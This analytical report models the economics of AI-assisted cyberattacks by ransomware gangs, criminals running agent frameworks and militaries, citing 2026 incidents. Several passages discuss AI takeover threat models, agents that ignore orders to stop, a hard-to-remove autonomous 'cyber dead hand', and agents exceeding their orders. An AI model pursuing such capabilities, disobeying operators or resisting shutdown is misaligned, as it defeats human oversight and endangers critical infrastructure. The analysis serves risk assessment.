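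Without the supplier, detection by the target would again limit how long an operation lasts. Extra training in avoiding detection would then become worthwhile, and the group would have to fund it alone or find a model that already had the skill. Red teams, which companies hire to test their networks by attacking them, might also pay a developer to provide that skill. Mandiant's red teams already use AI-driven techniques, and a tester who wants to imitate BRICKSTORM faithfully needs an agent that is just as hard to detect.

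## Speed and scale: what ransomware rewards

A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and after that it gains little from hiding in the network. The hard part is reaching that point before defenders remove it. Speed means a short time from entry to damage, and scale means the number of victims a gang handles at once. A gang can have one without the other. For example, a gang that locks a hospital's files within an hour of breaking in is fast, but it operates on a small scale if it then negotiates for three weeks and attacks nobody else.

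### Brokers, suppliers and affiliates

Several specialists usually share the work. An initial access broker breaks into networks and passes the access to others. A software supplier writes the program that locks the files, and often runs the website where victims negotiate. Affiliates carry out the attack with that program and give the supplier an agreed percentage of each ransom. They increasingly start from somebody else's break-in. Kutscher reports that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024.

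Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ransom is $200,000, one victim in four pays, and the affiliate keeps 80%. If 78% of attacks finish before the defenders notice, the affiliate can expect about $31,000 from each network it enters, and it should never pay a broker more than that for access. The supplier can expect about $7,800 from the same attack without entering the network. It earns most by signing up more affiliates, so it cares about scale. A broker who sells access at a fixed price also earns more by selling more, and is paid before the attack begins.

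The affiliate bears most of the loss when defenders discover an attack halfway through, so it has the most reason to pay for concealment. But halving the detection rate during a five-day attack would raise its expected take by only about $4,100, so it should spend no more than that per attack on hiding better.

### What a faster attack is worth

Suppose that an affiliate's crew works on one victim at a time and that each attack takes T days. The crew starts 30/T attacks a month. If h is again the detection rate, the chance of finishing an attack undetected is e^(−hT). Let q be the chance that the victim pays and R the ransom. The crew's monthly income, before it pays the supplier and the broker, is then

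(30/T) · e^(−hT) · q · R.

With h at 0.05 and T at five days, the crew starts six attacks a month and finishes 4.7 of them. Halving h raises this to 5.3, which is 13% more income. Halving T instead lets the crew start twelve attacks a month and finish 10.6, which is 127% more income. An attack's chance of success depends only on the product of h and T, so halving T always raises it as much as halving h does, and also doubles the number of attacks. A long-term spy's income, by contrast, was v/h, which doubles when h halves and hardly depends on how fast the spy got in.

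The formula assumes that a discovered crew wastes the rest of its five days. A crew that moves straight on to the next victim loses less by getting caught, so concealment is worth even less to it. Halving h then adds about 7%, while halving T adds about 113%.

These results hold only if the crew is limited by its working time. A gang may instead be limited by how many networks it can get into, or by how many locked victims its negotiators can deal with.

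| What limits the gang | Gain from halving the detection rate | Gain from halving the attack time |
|---|---|---|
| The crew's working time | 13% | 127% |
| The number of networks it can enter | 13% | 13% |
| The number of ransoms it can negotiate | None | None |

If a ransomware gang has a fixed supply of victims, working faster leaves it idle for more of the month, and the only benefit is that defenders have less time. If the gang is limited by how quickly it can negotiate, more attacks add to the backlog of negotiations, and it would do better to pay for help with negotiating.

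Haste can also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A crew that skips the search for valuable files may have to accept a smaller ransom, and one that works carelessly will set off more alarms. In the example, though, a crew with plenty of victims still gains by halving the attack time if the expected ransom, qR, falls by up to 56%. If the ransom stays the same, the crew still gains until the detection rate rises from 5% a day to about 38%, a more than sevenfold increase.

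### Minutes and seconds

The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to others on the network. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* puts the 2025 average for criminals at 29 minutes. The company calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

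CrowdStrike sells protection against fast intruders, and its summaries emphasise the extremes. Breakout is also only one step in an attack. Saving 19 minutes shortens a five-day attack by about a quarter of one percent, so it hardly affects how many victims a crew can attack in a month. A quick breakout still helps the crew, because defenders can easily disconnect a single infected laptop but have a much harder job once the intruder has reached other machines.

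Kutscher reports that Mandiant found an even sharper drop in the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second group, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is too short to negotiate a sale. The access partners now often install the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection, so the second group can begin work as soon as it connects.

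New infections may be much easier to lose than old ones, because ordinary antivirus software removes a lot of malware without anyone investigating. This could explain why hand-offs became shorter. If fresh infections last a day on average, an eight-hour wait loses 28% of them. At a detection rate of 5% a day, the same wait would lose only 1.7% of footholds, and the affiliate could work on other victims in the meantime, so avoiding the wait seems to gain too little to explain the change. Mandiant's advice that defenders treat routine malware alerts as signs of a coming attack fits the idea that new infections are easier to lose. Hand-offs may also have become shorter because regular partners no longer need to look for a buyer each time.

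### Making victims pay

A gang can also raise q and R, and so its income, by making it harder for a victim to refuse. A company with good backups can restore its files and ignore the demand, if it doesn't mind the gang publishing its data. Kutscher describes a shift in 2025 towards destroying the means of recovery. Groups using the ransomware families Akira and Qilin targeted backups, the systems that control user accounts, and the software that manages virtual machines. An attacker who locks the storage that many virtual machines share can stop all of them at once, without being blocked by the security software running inside each one.

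This gives gangs a reason to spend a little longer inside a victim's network. If a crew needs one more day to find and destroy the backups, T rises from five days to six, which by the formula costs about 21% of monthly income. The extra day is worthwhile if it raises the chance of payment from 25% to 32%. Gangs therefore have reason to give up some speed for a better chance of payment, and a tool that only locked files faster would meet only part of their needs.

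Total ransom income is hard to establish because many victims pay quietly. Ransomware was not among the ten crime types with the largest reported losses in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints. The tenth, credit card and cheque fraud, came to $282 million, so reported ransomware losses were presumably lower. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, cost victims $3 billion, and investment fraud cost them $8.6 billion.

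The comparison understates ransomware losses, because the figures omit attacks that companies don't report to the FBI and may count losses from stolen data under a different heading. Losses also differ from the criminals' income. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the money available to criminals comes from deceiving people. If criminals' spending on AI follows their earnings, a lot of it will go towards persuasive messages and fake identities, and ransomware crews will account for only part of the rest.

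### AI agents in criminal hands

During 2026, criminals moved from asking AI models for help to letting agents run whole parts of an operation. In May, Google reported what it considered the first zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to use it for mass exploitation, but implementation errors probably interfered.

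An attacker had more success in a second-quarter case that Mandiant investigated. The intruder, who was probably after money, had taken over an organisation's cloud systems and installed a framework with several AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign to collect passwords and keys in less than six hours. That time included building the tools, which would once have been a substantial project in itself. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and changed the internet addresses they used, without anyone directing each step. They obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

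In September, Google said it had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, but its next report, in November, described one. Google had found an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent, which connects several language models, some of them running locally. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the framework compares a web application's code before and after a security patch to work out which flaw the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Comments in its settings were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

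The exploit_agent framework works on flaws that already have a patch, so it depends on the days or weeks before everyone installs the patch. It shortens the time between a patch's release and the break-in, which comes before the period T in the formula. This speed increases scale because fewer targets have installed the patch when the attacker is ready. If half of the remaining vulnerable websites install a patch each week, an attacker who is ready after two days finds twice as many open targets as one who needs nine. CrowdStrike's figures show that the useful period has become short. For flaws with published demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 occurred within 48 hours of publication.

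It is less clear how much exploit_agent has achieved. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the framework's own exploits had obtained the data. The setup was labelled a pilot on the server. The server also had scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors. Criminals evidently compete for the same weak websites, so an attacker can gain by arriving first even if the defenders never react.

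The FBI has warned about another framework, ARTEX, which someone using the name "Autumn-27" released in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. Criminals were using it by August. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

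Another ARTEX case shows how easily reports can inflate the scale of such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that a compromise affecting a cloud backup service's customers had given access to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says that the number refers to attempted sign-ins and doesn't establish that any worked. An agent can attempt thousands of sign-ins very cheaply, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of damage.

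The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that researchers had found over 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels by early November, though some may belong to legitimate testers. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its criminal users mostly connect it to DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which the FBI says show no observable guardrails when a user describes the task as security testing.

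### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

The clearest figures on scale come from a campaign that used Cairn, an open-source program for setting AI agents to work on a problem. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed Cairn installations that people were using maliciously, and watched them. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes the most active user. This person gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. From September 25, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies.

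Fagerland estimated that the models cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per successful break-in and $4 per attempt. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is an estimate, not a bill. The $5,000 leaves out the hacker's own time and any servers, but the hacker seems to have spent very little time on each victim, and even a cost several times higher would be small.

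Successful break-ins in the campaign took around 23 hours each, far longer than the best human intruders need to cross a network. If the failures took as long, the 1,200 attempts add up to about 1,150 days of work, and finishing them in less than a month means working on about 40 sites at once. The hacker gave up speed on each target to attack many in parallel, and the agents' time cost so little that the wait hardly mattered. In the formula, this multiplies the number of attacks without reducing T.

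Prices this low depend on the attacker not caring who the victims are. About 8% of the attempts succeeded, which is enough for a thief willing to steal from any shop's customers. Intellexa's 2021 offer, by comparison, was €9,000 for each additional phone, because its customers want particular people's phones, which are much better protected than a neglected website. An AI system attempting a takeover might be able to use any computers it could get for some purposes, such as running more copies of itself, but for others it would need particular targets. If a plan required access to ten specific networks and the AI had a 90% chance with each, it would get into all ten only about 35% of the time, and breaking into a hundred online shops would not make up for missing one.

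Attackers in other campaigns also favoured large numbers of targets. In August 2026, attackers used language models to test known flaws in the print management software PaperCut, draw up lists of targets and attack hundreds of organisations, according to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 software components in one day to collect credentials. The FBI's San Diego office, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year, according to Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026).

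These accounts describe stolen passwords, personal data and website access, with no mention of ransom demands. They are therefore indirect evidence about ransomware, although thieves paid per haul have much the same reasons to want speed and scale. The accounts also overrepresent careless criminals. Google found exploit_agent, and Fagerland found the Cairn campaign, because the operators had left their servers open to the internet. More cautious groups may be using agents quite differently.

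### Why the agents are noisy

Google's November report says that, at this stage, these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports the same tradeoff and notes that the tools leave noisy forensic traces. The tools' traffic and code make them easier to catch than a careful human. An agent that tries one approach after another will produce many failures, which a watchful target can see in its logs.

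A noisy attack can still succeed because defenders need time to act on an alert. Suppose they take r days to cut off an intruder after noticing one. An attack that takes T days then fails only if they notice it more than r days before it would finish. If h is the detection rate, the chance of success is e^(−h(T−r)) when T is longer than r, and 100% when T is shorter, however high h is. For example, a security team that needs four hours to respond cannot stop a three-hour attack, even if it notices the attack in the first minute. The FBI similarly says that ARTEX may set off alarms, but its speed leaves little time for a coordinated response.

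The three hours in the FBI's warning run only until the attackers gain privileged access, before most of the damage, so real attacks take longer. Defenders can also shorten r by letting software isolate suspicious machines automatically. The response may then take seconds, and the gang's success again depends on not being noticed. A noisy attack can therefore succeed only while the defence relies on people who have to read an alert, confirm it and get permission to disconnect something.

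Criminals may have chosen to give up stealth, as Google's phrase could suggest, or they may have had no choice because the available agents were noisy but still useful. The payoff formula can't distinguish between these explanations, because it predicts that a gang with many victims would accept the noise in either case. Comparing noisy and quiet agents at the same speed would help, but nobody has published such a comparison.

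Google expects the activity to become stealthier as the tools and the language models behind them improve, but it gives no date or measure of stealth to check the forecast against. The forecast relies on general progress in AI and does not require gangs to pay for stealthier agents. A gang that would spend very little to halve its detection rate will still accept that improvement if it comes with the next model. Stealthier criminal agents would therefore be poor evidence that criminals had funded stealth.

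### Criminals who need to stay hidden

Ransomware gangs pay for ways to disable or get around companies' security software, which can stop a file-locking program as it starts. These methods have to work only for the final hours of an attack, but they have to work on many victims. Each method also stops working quickly, because a security company that recognises it at one customer can block it at all the others. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such a method has low Stealth and often low Persistence, which favours using it immediately and widely. Gangs therefore need a steady supply of new methods, but they don't much need the patience that keeps a spy hidden for a year. Writing new variants of a program is close to ordinary coding work.

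CrowdStrike reports that one criminal group used AI-generated scripts to steal passwords faster and to erase forensic evidence. Erasing evidence may help attackers stay anonymous more than it helps them hide the attack.

A crew that steals data before locking the files has to stay undetected for longer. Suppose a crew can lock a network in two days, or take three more days to copy files first, with h still at 0.05. The short attack finishes 90% of the time and the long one 78%. For a crew with few victims, stealing the data is worthwhile if it raises the expected payment from a completed attack by at least 16%. For a crew with plenty of victims, that payment must nearly triple, because the crew could attack two and a half times as many networks in the same period if it skipped the theft. Gangs that pick a few rich companies should therefore spend longer in each network, and more money on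 concealment, than gangs that attack whoever they can. Faster copying reduces the time a crew must stay hidden, and the cases in which data was stolen within minutes suggest that some crews no longer need days.

Access brokers may need to stay hidden for longer than their customers do. If a foothold has a 5% chance of being detected each day, a broker who spends a month looking for a buyer has only a 22% chance of keeping it that long. Such a broker should value concealment and lasting access, much as a spy does. A broker who hands over access within 22 seconds doesn't need to stay hidden, so the closer partnerships Mandiant describes have probably reduced what brokers would pay for concealment.

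The Cairn campaign departs from the pattern. TechRadar reports that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which could be used later to steal money. Someone who copies card details as customers type them in earns a little every day until the shop notices. That income follows the spy's formula, v/h. The hacker used a noisy, parallel method to get in, but would need to stay hidden to profit afterwards.

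In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it's giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026), Jackson Reed, who founded the AI start-up Barding Defense, predicts that more criminals will stay in networks to spy or manipulate data, and mentions insider trading on an industrial scale. Reed is helping to build a product against such attacks, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an edge in long, targeted operations, though AI also makes it easier for ordinary criminals to get started.

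Automation gives Reed's prediction some support. Once agents do most of the work, a crew's own time no longer limits the number of attacks, and the supply of worthwhile victims may become the limit instead. Halving T then loses its large advantage over halving h, as the table above shows. But the supply of victims may also grow. Google found that published software flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, which gives criminals more ways to break in.

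A very fast gang would gain little from hiding better, even if victims were scarce. If an attack takes three hours and the daily detection rate h is 0.05, halving that rate raises the gang's income by only about 0.3%. Long concealment would be worth much to the gang only if it switched from collecting ransoms to selling information or skimming payments.

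## Reliability under command: what military operations reward

A commander who sends aircraft past an enemy radar at 2 a.m. needs that radar to be off at 2 a.m. A cyberattack that disables it at breakfast is useless, and one that also shuts down a nearby hospital may do more harm than good. If headquarters cancels the raid, the cyberattack has to stop as well. Reliability under command therefore has four parts, and a weapon or an AI agent can have some of them without the others:

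- Success when ordered: the attack has the intended effect on its target.
- Correct timing: the effect begins when the commander needs it and lasts long enough.
- Effects within limits: the attack leaves other systems alone.
- Obedience to changed orders: the agent stops, waits or switches targets when told to.

NotPetya, a worm that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, destroyed data on a huge number of computers. But it also spread to Russia, and its makers could not call it back.

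A takeover would need success and timing. Limits and obedience can each mean either an ability or a disposition. The ability to confine an attack would help an AI system that depended on the power grid, but a disposition to respect limits set by humans would stop it from attempting a takeover. Similarly, many copies of an AI system might have to follow changing instructions from one another, but a system that always stops when its operators tell it to can't seize power from them. An army that pays for all four parts is therefore paying for some of the competence a takeover requires and for habits that would prevent one.

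### The commander's payoff

Suppose a plan works only if k targets fail together, and each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The plan then succeeds with probability p^k.

| Chance of success per attack | Two targets | Five targets | Ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Raising each attack's chance of success from 80% to 95% more than doubles the chance of disabling all five targets, from 33% to 77%. For a thief who attacks many unrelated websites, the same improvement adds only 19% to successful break-ins. Late attacks also count as failures. If each attack works 95% of the time but arrives on time in only 90% of those cases, the chance of disabling all five targets falls from 77% to 46%.

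The commander also has to subtract the cost of accidents. Let V be the value of a successful plan, u the chance that any one attack causes serious unintended damage, and D the cost of that damage. The expected payoff is

V·p^k − k·u·D.

The next table uses invented numbers: five targets, a plan worth $100 million, and accidents that cost $200 million each.

| Method | Chance that the plan works | Expected cost of accidents | Expected payoff |
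|---|---|---|---|
| One attack per target, p = 80%, u = 5% | 33% | $50 million | −$17 million |
| Two attacks per target, p = 80%, u = 5% | 82% | $100 million | −$18 million |
| One attack per target, p = 95%, u = 5% | 77% | $50 million | $27 million |
| One attack per target, p = 99%, u = 5% | 95% | $50 million | $45 million |
| One attack per target, p = 95%, u = 2.5% | 77% | $25 million | $52 million |

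With a tool that works 95% of the time, this commander gains more by halving the accident rate than by making the tool almost perfect. A commander who doesn't care about accidents could instead make up for poor reliability with numbers, since attacking each target twice with the 80% tool gives a better chance of success than attacking once with the 95% tool. That only works if the two attacks fail for different reasons, and two copies of the same AI model may well make the same mistake.

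Disobedience adds another cost. If the commander calls off an attack with probability c, the agent ignores that order with probability i, and an unwanted attack costs X, the expected loss is c·i·X. With a 10% chance of cancellation, an agent that ignores one such order in five, and a cost of $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million per operation. The expected loss rises sharply when a ceasefire is close.

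How much an army will pay for the last two parts therefore depends on how much it minds accidents and unwanted attacks. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales* that attackers with a high appetite for risk can tolerate unreliable AI systems, because they gain when the systems work and lose little when the systems fail. Such a buyer would still pay for success and timing, the parts that help a takeover.

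### Speed, intensity and control

Money may not be able to buy a commander speed, intensity and control in the same cyber operation. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two, and that an attacker can maximise at most two. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines the severity of the effects with the number of targets. Control covers both the target system and the effects of manipulating it.

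A cyberattack has to use the victim's own systems secretly, because a victim who notices can delete the malware and patch the flaw. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and so makes more mistakes. An attacker who enters more systems is more likely to be noticed. Keeping tight control takes longer and usually means hitting fewer or less sensitive targets.

Maschmeyer tests this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, four of which he attributes to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence. Three of them show the pattern.

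| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Where control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power, for up to six hours | Staff restored power by switching to manual control |
| Power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes | The hackers entered the wrong addresses, so the attempt to cause lasting damage failed |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About six months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | The worm reached 65 countries, including Russia |

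In 2015 the hackers also had luck. The electricity companies had all discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none of them acted on it.

By speed, Maschmeyer means how quickly an attack can be prepared, not whether it starts when a commander needs it. An attack that takes 19 months to prepare can still start at the right minute if someone knew 19 months earlier that they would want it. He measures control by early discovery, failure to produce effects, the time defenders need to undo those effects, and collateral damage, but not by whether the attackers could have cancelled the attack.

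The evidence is thin for such a general claim. The 2016 operation had the longest preparation of the three but still failed. Maschmeyer attributes the failure to its greater ambition, but a mistake about network addresses could have ruined a modest attack just as easily. Five operations in one conflict are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. According to Ewbank (2025), a later book by Maschmeyer also draws on evidence from Cold War covert action.

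Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that these trade-offs are not specific to hacking, because bomber commanders in the Second World War faced the same ones. He also thought that secrecy should count as a fourth variable, and that attacks which reach thousands of victims through one shared product can have far more effect than Maschmeyer allows. The Russian intrusion through SolarWinds software, for example, opened 18,000 organisations to the attackers.

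Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that a bomb keeps its destructive power even when the enemy knows it is coming, whereas an exploit becomes useless once the victim patches the flaw. He accepted that attacks can reach enormous numbers of victims, but asked what goal this would serve if the attacker can't predict the result. His argument is strong for a commander who needs five particular targets to fail, but weaker for an attacker who would be satisfied with general chaos.

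The other criticism comes from Timothy Neslony, who spent two decades in American offensive cyber operations. *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (Neslony, 2026) argues that the trade-off results from how the United States built its cyber force. US Cyber Command inherited the patient habits of the National Security Agency, and most of its roughly 6,200 people can only use tools that others have built in advance. When a tool doesn't fit the target, the operation stalls. A few dozen experts can write and alter tools as they go, and Neslony says they consistently achieve speed, control and intensity together. He wants to put their methods into AI agents that handle scouting, checking access and choosing tools, so that ordinary operators can act within 30 minutes.

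Neslony's examples only partly answer Maschmeyer's point. Neslony opens with a hostage rescue in which special forces needed cyber operators to find one person. That task requires speed and accuracy but very little destruction. He gives no case in which an expert disabled a well-defended power grid in half an hour, and he accepts that such attacks can take months or years.

AI might still weaken the trade-off between speed, intensity and control, since much of the delay comes from human work. Withers notes that sophisticated attacks need months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. If agents did that work in a day, a commander could have much more control for the same delay. Maschmeyer expects technology to shift the balance between the three without removing the conflict, because an attacker would still depend on flaws in somebody else's system and on going unnoticed. This matters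 for takeover because an AI system seizing power would probably need all three at once, and agents that relaxed the trade-off for an army would also relax it for a takeover attempt.

### Operations that need access in advance

The kind of operation determines whether a commander needs a spy's skills. In his 2022 book *Offensive Cyber Operations*, Daniel Moore separates presence-based from event-based operations. In a presence-based operation, the attackers break into the target's network and stay there for a long time before attacking. An event-based operation uses a tool that acts on the target directly and immediately, with no long stay beforehand.

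Both Ukrainian blackouts were presence-based operations, whereas event-based operations look more like electronic warfare. When Israeli aircraft bombed a site in Syria in 2007 without losing a plane, some analysts speculated that an airborne system called Suter had taken over the Syrian radars from outside. Maschmeyer points out that nobody has confirmed this and that Israel may have just jammed the radars.

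The two kinds of operation reward different skills. A presence-based attack can succeed only if the foothold is still there when the order comes, so p depends on concealment and lasting access. An event-based operation doesn't need a foothold, but the army has to pay for a tool that works the first time on equipment it may never have touched, and for testing on copies of that equipment. AI agents could blur this distinction. An agent able to break in and reach the right machine within an hour would let a commander order at short notice an attack that now takes months of presence.

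### What armed forces ask for

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, contain the clearest written demand for all four parts. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot.

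But the directive exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, so an armed drone must pass tests that the directive doesn't impose on an AI agent attacking a power station. Other rules still apply to such an agent, including the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and to keep civilian harm in proportion. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army's cyber institute observe that these principles assume a human weighs them. They also report that recent presidential orders on AI have produced no new policies or authorities for its use in cyber operations.

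American strategy has meanwhile moved towards using such agents. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt agentic AI quickly, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. "Disruption" suggests attacks on an adversary's networks. Only the word "securely" in that promise relates to whether agents stay within limits and obey orders, and it sets no standard that suppliers would have to meet.

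Public budgets include more money for autonomous machines than for cyber agents. The Pentagon's request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for aircraft, boats and other vehicles. The July 2025 tax and spending law provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific and $250 million for Cyber Command's work on AI. Forbes reported in November 2025 that Cyber Command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that automates attacks on foreign networks. None of these totals shows how much goes into reliability. Secret budgets may be much larger, so the public figures are a poor measure of the whole military cyber market.

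The available evidence on China concerns capability. Withers describes dozens of government-backed programmes to automate the search for software flaws and ways to exploit them. Many are joint efforts between universities, companies and the military. China may impose strict rules on how its units use the resulting tools, but the programmes reward finding flaws, which does little to make the tools more obedient.

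Russia's record suggests that it accepts a lot of collateral damage. NotPetya hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, and Withers puts the worldwide damage at over $10 billion. Research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Just Security, found that Russian cyberattacks became cruder within weeks of the full-scale invasion in 2022, as units used up what they had prepared. A force in that position would want AI agents that could prepare new attacks quickly, and it might accept less control to get them.

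Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, fear that this will happen generally. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous system that plans and carries out cyber operations. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. They thought separate AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack, but that there was still no module that could reliably choose and direct the final action. In their imagined example, a state tells the agent to disrupt an election. Without further help, the agent learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, and it wipes the servers and backups the day before printing.

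Dubber and Lazar expect states to deploy such agents before testing them properly, for two reasons. A state can coerce others by threatening their electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons might find this especially attractive.

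Militaries usually want systems that obey, and most of those systems should stop when they lose contact with their commanders. A dead hand would instead have to treat lost contact as a reason to attack. It would also have to survive enemy attempts to find and remove it beforehand. A state that bought one would be paying for an agent that acts on its own and is hard to shut down, which is close to what an AI takeover needs.

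States have good reasons to hesitate. The agent could mistake a broken cable for an attack, and the state would then have started a war by accident. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly signalled that they prefer to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Dubber and Lazar cite no purchase of a cyber dead hand, so for now the idea suggests what a state might want but isn't evidence of spending.

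They also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for war, arguing that software can understand a computer network more easily than a battlefield because each packet of data comes with labels in a standard format. The simple worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage even though they couldn't adapt. Those worms show how little reliability an attacker needs to cause damage, but a commander who wants only five particular systems to fail at 2 a.m. needs far more.

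### How reliable AI agents are

The tasks an AI model can handle get much shorter as a user demands more reliability. METR estimates that GPT-5.2 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about six and a half hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 55 minutes. METR fits a logistic curve in which success falls as the logarithm of task length rises, and extending the curve through those two points gives a 95% success rate only for tasks of about six minutes. Even 95% might be too low for a commander with five targets, because the chance of succeeding on all five would be about 77% if failures were independent.

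A model with a curve of the same shape would need a 50% time horizon of around 65 hours to complete one-hour tasks 95% of the time. This estimate is rough, because a few faulty test tasks can make a model look unreliable at the top of the scale. Newer models handle much longer tasks than GPT-5.2, so its figures are most useful for showing the gap between a model's time horizon at 50% and at higher reliability. Because of that gap, a commander can learn little from a 50% horizon about what a model can do on command.

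The UK AI Security Institute has a test closer to military use, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 out of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, that rate would mean about 96% success on each step, so a model can be very good at every part of an attack and still fail most of the time. On the same assumptions, a plan that needed five such networks at once would succeed in about one attempt in 400.

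Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty, and newer models probably do better. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so a failed step did not give the attacker away. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that even the most capable models need several tries to succeed in multi-stage attacks, which is a bigger problem for a military commander than for a criminal.

Dotterrer and colleagues also report that agents often stop after reaching one objective when others remain, and that minor configuration errors can distract them from a serious flaw nearby. GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 built for programming, scored zero on one benchmark of long, realistic attacks. These findings predate the strongest current models, and are likely to become outdated sooner than the group's observation that no benchmark it knows of measures whether an agent weighs the risk of revealing who sent it,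 keeps an operation secret over a long campaign, or judges when to hold back a valuable tool.

Success is therefore the best-measured of the four parts. A buyer who knows that an agent can finish an attack still knows very little about whether it would stay within its limits or stop when told. Several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their orders suggest that skill doesn't guarantee either quality. An army might want to fund these qualities separately, but ordinary companies also want agents that do as they are told. Military money would add most in unusual conditions, such as when an enemy is trying to deceive the agent.

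### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-linked hacking group that has broken into American critical infrastructure. US agencies believe it did so to prepare disruptive attacks for a major crisis or war. In February 2024, they said the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They inferred a military purpose partly from the choice of victims, which included water and energy companies with little information of value to spies. China denies involvement, and the same access could also be used to gather information.

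If it is right, an army was paying for years of concealment and lasting access. The payoff shows why. Suppose a crisis is equally likely to begin on any day, with chance λ, and that a working foothold is worth W when it does. If the daily detection rate is h, the expected value of the foothold is

W·λ/(λ + h).

With one crisis expected every ten years and a detection rate of 0.5% a day, the foothold has about a 5% chance of surviving until the crisis. Halving the detection rate raises this to about 10%. When crises are much rarer than discoveries, the formula is close to λW/h, which is the spy's formula v/h with λW in place of the daily value of information. A military preparing for a distant war therefore has nearly the same reason to hide as a spy does.

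An army has a stronger reason if it needs several footholds at once. If losing any one of five would spoil the plan, the rate of loss rises from h to 5h and the chance of being ready drops from 5% to about 1%. The army can respond by entering many more networks than it needs, or by breaking in again whenever it loses one. It would also want tools that stay usable until they are needed, a quality Axelrod and Iliev call Persistence.

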